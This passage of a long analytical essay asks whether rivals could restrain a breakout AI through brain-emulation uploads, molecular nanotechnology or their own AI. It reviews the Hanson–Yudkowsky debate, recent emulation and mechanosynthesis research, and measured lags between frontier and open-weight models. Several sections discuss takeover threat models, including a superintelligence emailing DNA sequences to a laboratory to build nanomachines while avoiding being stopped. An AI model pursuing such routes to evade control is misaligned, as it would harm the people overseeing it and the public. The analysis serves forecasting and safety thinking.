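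In his second answer, about profit, Hanson wrote that being good at making uploads doesn't necessarily make a firm good at making cheaper ones. He argued that a firm using its own uploads gives up the rent it could charge for them. If buying from itself gave a firm such an advantage, companies would merge into giant conglomerates, but conglomerates often do better after breaking up. James Miller added that a follower with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed. Yudkowsky replied that many software companies keep their code private and sell only what it produces. Shulman answered that no follower can buy the first project's design at any price, and that this design is cheap enough to turn money into research at a far higher rate.

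I think the disagreement is largely about cost.

If an upload is only slightly cheaper than a human employee, the leader can afford no more workers than any other rich firm. If an upload costs a hundredth of a salary, the leader can have a hundred times the workforce for the same money until somebody else finds the design. So Hanson's story fits a world where computing power is the last requirement for uploads to be met, and Shulman's fits one where the cell model is the last.

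Hanson's third answer, which he also gave Yudkowsky, was that fear of war can cause war. He thought people would adopt uploads for the same reason as any other technology that lowers costs, whereas nuclear weapons are good only for fighting. He added that governments have wasted a great deal of money on races they thought they had to win, and tend to overestimate the advantage of being first. Shulman denied that he was ruling out peace. He argued that an arms race with a winner-take-all technology in sight needs either treaties with inspection or trust in the leader's motives, and he preferred treaties. Even if Hanson was right that nobody has to treat uploads as a weapon, one powerful government that did so would be enough to prevent their peaceful adoption.

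### Whether uploads would restrain an AI

Uploads would help a defender at first. A country could copy its best computer security experts thousands of times to find the weaknesses an AI might exploit. The copies would need no training and would already know how to work with human institutions.

Uploads might not stay useful for long against an AI that kept improving. Yudkowsky argued that uploads, as modified humans, would have the usual human weaknesses and might resent their treatment or slowly go insane. He also thought it would be difficult to modify a brain without superhuman intelligence. He saw a problem in Hanson's forecast of huge savings, because anyone who understood upload software well enough to make it a thousand times more efficient without driving the uploads mad could also make them smarter. The uploads could then start a takeoff of their own.

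Uploads could also bring the AI takeoff forward. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine uploads that could study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies, all with working brains to experiment on, and found it hard to believe that they couldn't build a superhuman AI within a month. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon likewise held that emulation is not a stable resting point, though it might help people build AI safely. A world with cheap, fast uploads might therefore have little time to use them as a check.

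The risk that research towards uploads would speed up AI is a smaller worry. Yudkowsky suggested in 1999 that a wiring diagram of the brain would give AI builders a useful hint, but AI has since advanced a great deal without one. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

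### Where emulation stands

A connectome is a complete map of a brain's neurons and the connections between them. The table shows the largest maps that Zanichelli and colleagues found in autumn 2025, and what simulations of each animal can do.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest detailed map | What simulations reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times over | Crawling and other basic behaviour |
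| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole adult brain, male and female | Activity behind feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | Roughly 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | Some eye movements and responses to moving scenery |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the brain | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain | Rough whole-brain activity, with guessed wiring |

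*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a model from a group at Berkeley that used a complete map of the fly brain's wiring. When the group sent simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread, the resulting patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But most of the virtual brain stayed inactive, and the model did not fly, court or learn.

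In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a person has, but did not copy any particular person's brain. They inferred the wiring from a scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the synapses it should have. The simulation used 14,000 graphics chips and covered five minutes of brain time, running at 1/120th of natural speed.

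Sceptics often point out that there is still no convincing digital worm, although the real worm's wiring has been public since 1986. This is less damning than it seems because, as Schons explains, a crawling worm twists too much for microscopes to follow its neurons, and the best recordings cover only about half of them. It does show that researchers need to know how neurons behave as well as how they connect, and nobody has yet recorded 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

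Learning is the largest gap. Most simulations keep the strength of every synapse fixed, so they cannot form memories. Researchers would like to watch the same synapses for days to find the rules by which they change, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that an upload with slightly wrong rules might resemble a person on a long course of drugs, recognisable but with a different temperament. That would be a serious fault if the upload had been chosen as a guard because the original person was loyal.

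So the missing requirement is now mainly the cell model, rather than the computing power that Sandberg and Bostrom expected to wait for. Computing is still expensive, however. The 2026 essay estimates that one human upload would need about 20,000 top AI chips and cost $40,000 an hour. At that price, a good cell model that appeared tomorrow would not put anyone out of work. But if computing became ten times cheaper every 6.4 years, the slowest of the roadmap's trends for processing, the same hour would cost about $15 by 2048. The longer the cell model takes, the cheaper the first uploads would be, and the closer their arrival would be to Hanson's sudden case.

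### The likely order of arrival

The cost of mapping has fallen quickly, from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 per neuron in recent projects on small animals. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected a mouse connectome to take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly for people to check the computer's tracing. Schons now thinks that better software and new ways of enlarging and colouring tissue could cut this to about five years and $100 million.

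A working emulation is harder. Schons expects a good one of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he optimistically estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human one would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. He allows that the mouse could cost ten times as much and take another ten years, and that the human could take another 20 to 50 years. He also estimates that a first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment, so his figure for the whole emulation makes sense only if scanning becomes much cheaper.

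Schons expects researchers to build even that human emulation by combining data from many brains, which would give them a generic human brain without any one person's memories or skills. A project could not use it to copy its best engineer or its most loyal officer, so it would not be the kind of upload that Hanson and Shulman had in mind.

AI is advancing much faster than brain emulation, so on present trends it would be very surprising if uploads came first. General-purpose AI models already do many kinds of expert work, while the best model of a fly brain can respond to sugar. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. The field's funding is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI.

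AI could speed up emulation, but perhaps not enough to matter in a sudden takeoff. Schons doubts that it would speed up every stage, since much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry sets the pace. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reaches a similar conclusion even for a world that already has AI of roughly human ability. Laboratory neurons take one to three months to mature, and a careful project would test its methods on mice before destroying a human brain. The essay estimates that the whole process would take six months if everything went right, and more realistically over a year. Rivals who started at the beginning of a six-month takeoff would therefore probably finish too late. They might finish in time if the takeoff lasted several years, but the leader could make uploads too.

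By then uploads might add little, because the chips needed to run one could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. According to the essay, early uploads would also probably run at no more than about five times human speed, because the chips have to keep exchanging signals. That is far below the ten thousand times human speed that made a one-day lead so dangerous in Yudkowsky's upload race. The essay's figures are rough estimates, made with an AI model's help. Simpler brain models might cut the computing needed a thousandfold, but that would not remove the delays in the laboratory.

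The main exception is a world that stops developing AI. If a global ban held for long enough, emulation could catch up, and emulations of trusted people might be worth their price. The essay gives only about a 1 percent chance that the world both agrees on such a ban and that uploads prove useful during it.

The chance that uploads exist in time therefore depends most on the date of a breakout. Suppose, for illustration, that a breakout has a 60 percent chance of coming before 2035, a 25 percent chance of coming between 2035 and 2050, and a 15 percent chance of coming later. Suppose also that the chance of having useful uploads by then is practically zero in the first case, 5 percent in the second and 40 percent in the third. The overall chance is about 7 percent, and more than four fifths of it comes from breakouts after 2050, so relying on uploads to restrain an AI mostly means relying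 on the breakout to come late.

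## Whether molecular nanotechnology would come first and what it would change

Rivals with a molecular factory could use cheap chemicals to make weapons, computers and more factories. This might let a country with mediocre AI defend itself against a project with much better AI. But the leading project could use such a factory too, and because the factories can make copies of themselves, any head start would grow.

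### Drexler's assemblers and the leading force

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He started from the molecular machines that already exist in nature. A 2007 edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, describes the proteins in living cells as lumpy and unusually flexible, because they contain few atoms and many of the bonds can bend or rotate, but they still have parts of different shapes that do useful work. Drexler proposed using proteins to build stiffer machines, which would then build an *assembler*. It would position reactive molecules to make almost any stable structure, including another assembler.

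Eric Drexler first envisioned assemblers that resembled bacteria and could live off their surroundings, but he later preferred factories the size of a refrigerator. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes a factory he designed in 1992. Small organic molecules would enter in solution, ten stages of machinery would join them into larger and larger parts, and about an hour later the factory would deliver a product weighing about a kilogram.

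Drexler expected that whoever first had self-copying assemblers would, for a while, be able to dominate everyone else. He also worried about grey goo, replicators that spread out of control and consume the living world. He doubted that a ban would work, because countries that kept to it would hand the lead to those that did not. He hoped instead that a responsible "leading force", preferably democracies working together, would get there first and build defences before anyone else could build weapons. Engineers could design these defences on computers years before they had the tools to make them. The most important would be "active shields", machines that hunted dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria, with built-in limits to stop anyone from using them for conquest.

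Under this plan, everyone else depends on the leader's goodwill and on shields being ready in time, rather than on rivals checking the leader. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about both in 1999. He guessed that military replicators would arrive three months after the first assembler, shields against grey goo after a year, and uploading after four years. He thought there would never be a shield against replicators designed as weapons. If an American company built the first assembler, he expected the government to confiscate it and a dictatorship or a war to follow.

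His dates are guesses, but the order is plausible because a shield has to work everywhere and a weapon only where its owner uses it. On his timetable, a country that got its first assembler three months after the leader would have shields in month fifteen, a year after the leader could attack.

### A hundred groups, one of them a week ahead

In his 2008 post *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky asked whether nanotechnology would spread as computers had. Computers help to design better computers, yet no country ever used an early lead in computing to take over the world. He thought molecular factories might be different because they could make most of their own inputs. They could use atoms from their surroundings as flawless parts, and if they could make solar cells, they could also supply their own power.

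He imagined a hundred groups working on self-replicating machines, with one succeeding a week before the others. Freitas had calculated that some kinds of replicator could spread across the Earth in two days, so the first group would seem to win even a close race.

How much difference a week makes depends on how fast the factories copy themselves. If a factory takes a month to make another, a week adds about 18 percent to its owner's capacity. If it takes a day, one factory becomes 128 in a week. A one-kilogram factory that doubled every two hours would run out of energy or materials before the week ended, because uninterrupted doubling would give it more mass than the Earth.

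Yudkowsky then gave reasons to doubt his own story. Having replicators is not the same as ruling. The group would still need fusion weapons, surveillance bacteria or some other means of control, and somebody has to design those. A week might not be nearly enough, unless the rest of the world had already published fully tested designs for weapons that the new machines could build. (Drexler's plan to design everything in advance would remove some of this protection, since a leader that followed it would have its designs ready.)

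Debugging was the main reason he could believe in a gradual ascent. He found Drexler's technical assumptions properly cautious except for one, that a failed component always fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it takes millions of programmers to make computers do what people want. He expected designers of molecular machines to have the same trouble. This reason is weaker now than it was in 2008 because AI writes so much software, and a project with the best AI would probably also debug fastest.

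He also thought self-replication was a matter of degree. A factory might make 25, 50, 90 or 99 percent of its own parts and still need an expensive computer chip made elsewhere. By the time one country had machines that copied themselves from raw materials in the environment, others would have machines that copied themselves from prepared chemicals, or assembly lines that made similar machines. Their nuclear missiles would also still deter an attack with crude nanotechnology.

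The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose that a factory costs $1 million if its owner buys every part, and that the parts it makes for itself cost almost nothing. The next factory then costs $750,000 if the first can make 25 percent of it, $500,000 at 50 percent, $100,000 at 90 percent and $10,000 at 99 percent. With the same budget, a country at 90 percent can afford a tenth as many factories as a rival at 99 percent, which is a serious disadvantage but still leaves it with a large industry. The rival also depends on whoever makes the missing chip, and the chipmaker can refuse to sell. At 100 percent, neither money nor an embargo limits the owner, so most of the danger comes from the step from 99 to 100 percent.

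Even a gradual approach could be dangerous. Yudkowsky asked what would happen to nuclear deterrence if American intelligence reported that Russia would have self-replicating machines within a year, and Russian intelligence reported the same about America. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* argues that nuclear weapons produced a stalemate that self-replicating manufacturing would undo. Two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even if one has more warheads. But if arsenals can double every few days, each side has a strong reason to start building first, because the side that starts late may never catch up.

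### Why it matters whether uploads or nanotechnology come first

The upload race in which a one-day lead could be fatal comes from the same post and assumes that nanotechnology already exists. Yudkowsky thought the first uploads on computers built by molecular factories might run at ten thousand times human speed. The table shows how much working time a lead would give uploads, depending on the computers they run on.

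| Speed of uploads, compared with a human | Lead of 50 minutes | Lead of one day |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 30 seconds | 14 minutes |
| The same | 50 minutes | One day |
| 10,000 times | About a year | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 95 years | About 2,700 years |

In his scenario, the leading uploads also move down the table. They spend the first hour, about a year to them, raising their speed to a hundred thousand times human speed. The second hour gives them more than ten years, which they use to reach a million times human speed. Even a small lead can grow this way. If one state learns to make its uploads think 50 percent faster and its rivals learn the same trick 50 minutes later, its uploads gain about half a year of extra work. If they use that time to find two more improvements of the same size, they are running at more than three times their original speed when the rivals make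 their first improvement.

If somebody develops the same uploads before nanotechnology, on computers that can run them at only a hundredth of human speed, a one-day lead gives them less than 15 minutes of work at human speed. Faster computers arrive over the following years, and everyone can buy them. In the comments, Hanson asked whether the leading team was supposed to win by making far more computers than the others within the day. Yudkowsky answered that it would hardly need to make any, since about a cubic metre of nanotech computers and a megawatt of power might be enough. The danger comes from the hardware overhang that nanotechnology creates.

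The table includes only thinking time. If uploads running at ten thousand times human speed must wait a week for an experiment, they experience the wait as 190 years, but their lead over a rival doing the same experiment is still one day. Yudkowsky's scenario works best for research done entirely on a computer, such as improving the uploads' own software.

Yudkowsky thought somebody would sooner use the brute force of such computers to create a hostile AI. If he was right, developing nanotechnology first would be more likely to cause an AI breakout than to check one.

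### Are self-sufficient rivals less stable?

Yudkowsky meant the post to illustrate a general claim, that races become less stable as competitors make more of what they use. An ordinary company gets nearly all its technical progress from outside. If it creates 1 percent of the progress it relies on and makes its researchers 50 percent more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only half a percent. A competitor that produced all its own progress would speed up by the full 50 percent and could use the gain to make its next improvement.

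Manufacturing also slows things down at present. When a laboratory announces a battery that is 50 percent better, little happens for years because somebody must build a plant to make it, and often nobody does. In a world of molecular factories, a defence minister who heard that news might have five minutes before every enemy weapon contained the new battery. Yudkowsky added that the Victorians might have expected nuclear missiles to make the world unlivable, and that they would have been too pessimistic. He claimed that a world with molecular factories would need extra stabilising forces, but he did not rule them out.

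In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) had already argued that futurists imagine far too much self-sufficiency. Human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they needed, so people underestimate how much of their wealth comes from trade. For example, enthusiasts picture space colonies that import almost nothing from Earth, although a self-sufficient town in Antarctica would be easier to build and nobody wants one. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, he wrote, but small groups that trade do too, and they stay well ahead.

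Hanson called Drexler's general-purpose factory "genie nanotech". Rich economies then spent about 15 percent of their output on manufacturing but only about 5 percent on manufacturing equipment, which is the part that control over atoms promises to make cheap. A genie factory would also have to take any design, work out how to make it, check the quality, deal with waste and recover from errors, all in one box and without staff. Hanson pointed out that this would take AI far more advanced than anything available in 1999.

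The two men held fairly similar views on automation. In the comments on a 2008 reprint, Yudkowsky agreed that it would probably increase by degrees, as it had in DNA sequencing, with people looking after larger and larger systems until in some cases nobody was needed. Hanson replied that automated factories could still specialise and send one another parts. Yudkowsky observed that computers mostly don't work like this. Sending data takes very little effort, yet an ordinary computer does its hard calculations itself instead of sending them to distant specialised machines.

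Hanson's argument has held up poorly for software. He expected programs to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone built a single program that could pass for human in conversation, and general-purpose models have since proved him wrong. It has held up better for physical goods. The companies that build these models depend on chips, machine tools and materials from dozens of countries, and none is close to making its own.

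The argument is also about profitability, which may not matter to a government preparing for war. Germany made petrol from coal during the Second World War, although imported oil would have been much cheaper, because it could not count on imports. A self-sufficient molecular factory could be commercially inefficient and still very dangerous if it doubled every few days. Hanson's best point against a sudden breakout in nanotechnology is therefore the one about automation, because even an inefficient genie factory needs a very capable AI to run it.

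### The dispute over diamond machines

Drexler wanted to build with diamond or something similarly stiff, so that the parts of his machines would hold their shape. The method, *mechanosynthesis*, uses mechanical force to push reactive molecules together at a chosen place. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide.

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in an exchange with Drexler that this could not work. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 article from a publisher devoted to cryonics, summarises his two objections. A tool would need too many "fat fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction at once, and the fingers would be too "sticky" to release an atom reliably. Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. His tools would hold a small reactive group by a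 chemical bond, and the shape of the tool and the strength of competing bonds would determine where the group went.

*Grey goo is unlikely* makes a more detailed chemical case against replicators that live in the open and outcompete life. Adding carbon to diamond at ordinary temperatures requires very reactive ingredients, so it has to happen in a high vacuum. But a machine the size of a cell must keep taking in material, and gas would leak in with it. Its moving parts would also stick together unless liquid surrounded them. A machine full of water could use enzymes, as cells do, but enzymes must be floppy to work, and at room temperature they shake too violently for a rigid arm to place anything precisely. No known method removes carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature, so it is hard to see how a machine with a diamond shell could open it to divide.

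These are good reasons to doubt diamond bacteria, but they are much weaker objections to a factory inside a large vacuum chamber, which can have pumps, refrigeration and an electricity supply. One reader of the essay suggested combining the two approaches, using living cells to grow quickly in the wild and dry machinery to make valuable products such as computers. The dry machinery alone would be enough for a state that wanted weapons or chips.

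*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 review by a computational physicist, found that building even this had gone slowly. Freitas and Merkle had started a project in the early 2000s with four steps: demonstrate mechanosynthesis, use it to build complex structures, run many operations in parallel, and build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish the first three by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. They got much less money than they wanted, and every publication the reviewer found on their list was theoretical or computational. The reviewer called research on the method "fairly dead".

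### What laboratories can do in 2026

That verdict is now out of date. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, has carried out several kinds of mechanosynthesis. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and senses the atoms through a tiny electric current. The company reverses this arrangement by moving a flat silicon chip over tall, three-legged molecules. Each molecule serves both as the microscope's tip and as a tool that can add atoms to the chip or remove them.

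Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this method to place carbon. They first knocked two hydrogen atoms off the chip to prepare a site, then removed an iodine atom that capped the tool, exposing a reactive pair of carbon atoms. They switched off the voltage and moved the chip closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonded to it. When they pulled the chip away, the carbon came with it. They repeated this to form an X from 18 carbon atoms. They also added a second pair on top of a first to make a chain of four.

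One of their sequences used four transfers to build two such chains side by side. The four steps succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time, so a run without correction would produce the finished eight-atom structure about 70 percent of the time. This is impressive chemistry, but far too unreliable for a factory. Even at 99 percent per step, a thousand-step product would come out right about once in 23,000 attempts.

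In a companion study, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it tore out a silicon atom. The researchers could rarely plan more than about five operations in a row. They then replaced the germanium atom at the tool's centre with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, though its true failure rate could still be nearly 2 percent. Of those attempts, 100 were at 77 degrees above absolute zero, which is much easier to maintain than the 4 degrees used for the rest. The researchers used the new tool to remove about ten atoms in sequence, and when an operation left a stray atom on the surface, they could go back and pick it up.

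*Mechanosynthesis* concludes that Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems were, in these limited systems, design problems rather than laws of nature. The article is sympathetic to Drexler, but its conclusion seems fair because a tool did hold carbon and release it at the right place, and changing the tool's structure changed which reaction happened. The article also lists what is still missing, including reloadable tools, more kinds of atom, automatic correction, parallel operation and replication by an independent group.

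Molecular manufacturing is still far from the factory Drexler described in 1992, which was supposed to make a kilogram of product in an hour. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. A single tool that placed two atoms a second without error would need about 800 quadrillion years to place that many. Matching the factory's output would take an enormous number of tools working at once, and nobody has yet made one molecular tool that builds another.

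Machines made of DNA or protein avoid this difficulty, since they assemble themselves in water by the billion. Chemists can fold DNA into boxes, hinges and walkers, and in 2018 a group in Munich used electric fields to swing a DNA arm to chosen positions. Biochemists now use AI to design proteins that do not occur in nature, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. But the designers still rely on laboratories or living cells to make the ingredients. Living cells can copy themselves, but they cannot make a jet engine or a computer chip. Nobody has combined DNA or designed proteins into a machine that can build whatever design it receives, let alone copy itself from simple chemicals.

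### Whether it would precede powerful AI, and whom it would help

Most forecasts of nanotechnology have put its arrival much too early. According to a comment on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, Drexler predicted in 1995 that complete assemblers would exist by 2026. The best laboratory can now place 18 atoms in a pattern, while AI is doing original mathematics and writing much of the world's software. Unless AI progress stops, a general molecular factory will almost certainly come after powerful AI and will probably be one of its products.

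In a 2007 talk published by Self-Aware Systems, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro said that whichever of AI and molecular nanotechnology came first would bring the other within a few years. Nanotechnology would supply enough computing power to create AI by brute force, for example by modelling the human brain, and AI would solve the last problems holding back nanotechnology. His point about computing power no longer matters much. It is plausible that AI would lead to nanotechnology, but "a few years" may be optimistic because nearly every step between a four-atom chain and a working factory is still unsolved.

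Yudkowsky has long described a faster route, which a reader quotes under *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. A superintelligence works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, mixes the proteins that come back, and uses them to build a second generation of machines, which builds a third. AI can already predict the shapes of most proteins, so the first step looks much more plausible than it once did. The later steps need machines that nobody has designed and that have to work outside the computer. An AI could run its simulations faster and choose better experiments, but it would still have to wait for deliveries, reactions and repairs. If this took years, the AI would have to avoid being stopped during that time, or take power by other means and build the factories afterwards. If it took power first, nanotechnology would not have affected whether rivals could check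 it.

A small group would probably need AI to take over suddenly through nanotechnology. In *Re: Dreams of Autarky* (1999), Yudkowsky wrote that such a takeover would normally take a large country, or at least a small one or a major corporation, but that a small laboratory might manage it if AI could already do much of the design work when the first assembler appeared. AI now looks likely to be that capable by then, and the laboratory with the best AI designer would be the leader that rivals wanted to check.

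Mature nanotechnology would therefore help the leader more than it would help defenders. If one project finishes its first self-copying factory six months before another, and factories double every month, it has 64 factories when its rival has one. A rival's best opportunity comes earlier, while the leader still has to buy chips, chemicals and laboratory equipment. Suppliers can cut it off, and governments can inspect its buildings or threaten them with ordinary weapons.

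## How far rivals are behind the leading AI system

Uploads and molecular factories will probably arrive too late to restrain the first AI that breaks out, so its rivals would mostly have to rely on their own AI. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky could only guess how far apart AI projects would be. Several groups now measure the gap, but their estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of two or more.

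### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure a follower's lag by taking its best score today and finding the date when a leading model first scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. Most of the strongest models are *closed*, meaning their developers keep the trained parameters private and sell access.

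Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open-weight model in early December 2026. It scored 337 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over several years. The first closed model to score that high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the Kimi model was 93 days behind on 3 December. By then, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368.

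The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. A lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better. If a company releases a model every four months, and each is two months behind at release, the company is four months behind on average. Some of the figures below are lags at release and others are averages over time, which tend to be longer.

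### Other leading laboratories

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the top two models on the index in November were Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They were roughly tied, so the lag between the two companies was close to zero.

Google was probably less than three months behind. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60 points, about two fewer than GPT-6.2 Astra and three more than the older GPT-6 Astra, which had topped Epoch's index earlier in the autumn.

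Which laboratory leads also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but judged it bad at software engineering. Lee found a similar split in the previous round of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI then held the record in mathematics, while Anthropic was three points ahead in software. A company that trails slightly overall may therefore lead in the skill that matters most for a breakout, such as AI research.

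### Chinese developers

According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its index since 2023 came from the United States. For each day up to late 2025, Epoch measured how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

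CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got a similar figure by a different method. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. In July, CAISI found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

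### Anyone who can run an open-weight model

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so other countries, companies and private groups are usually about as far behind as the best Chinese developer. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimated 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI*, published in September 2026. It used data from METR, which rates AI systems by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

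Open-weight models are further behind in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber skills in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, the lag was about 7 months.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had reported a slightly shorter lag in cyber capabilities in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On simulated attacks against whole company networks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI considered the network attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. They may still be closer to what a rival would need, since a real attack or defence involves many steps.

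Tests of GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, show how much the estimated lag behind the leading AI system depends on the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports the shortest lag, using the main index from Artificial Analysis.

| Who measured GLM-5.2 | Kind of test | Closed model it matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
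| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Rivals also need enough computers to run a large model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Few private individuals could run a model that large. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch estimated that models small enough for a home computer were a year or less behind the leading models.

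### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Mozilla, citing Epoch, puts the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points, or about four months. But Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months.

The difference arises mainly because Epoch uses a generous rule to decide when a follower has caught up. Scores on the index are uncertain because they depend on which test results they include. Epoch therefore draws many random samples of the results and recalculates every model's score from each sample. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. An open-weight model can pass this test even if its main score is several points below the closed model's. Epoch notes that if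 it required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag would grow from four months to six.

For Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2.6, the choice of rule could change the lag by more than two months. Its score in late May 2026 was 151.6. The best closed score passed that on 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, so a strict comparison puts Kimi K2.6 a little over six months behind. If the generous rule also counted it as level with Gemini 3 Pro and with GPT-5.2, which scored only slightly higher, the lag would fall to less than four months, because the next better models came out on 5 February 2026.

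Rounding could account for the remaining discrepancy of about a month. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for the average gap was 7 to 11 points, and a 7-point gap equals six months at 14 points a year. The 14-point trend also covers a longer period than the four-month average. For early 2026, six to seven months is the better estimate to use in a forecast, because the four-month figure resolves uncertainty in the follower's favor.

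Epoch found that open-weight models lagged by an average of only three months between January 2023 and October 2025, while Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months over nearly the same period. The same rule probably explains part of this difference. Part of it is also real, since the best open-weight models were often American in the early years.

### How the measure misleads

A test is a poor measure of the gap between the best models once they get nearly everything right. In CAISI's ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about thirteen times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. If V4 Pro solves an easier task 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99.8 percent, a difference that a short exam could easily miss. On one school mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5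 scored 100. On a private test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

Within months, a test can become too easy to show how far ahead the leading system is. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent in July 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score for the model it is named after. Any better model will also score 100 percent, so the test can no longer measure the leader's advantage.

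Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI's tests put the lag at eight months. CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were private. *How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

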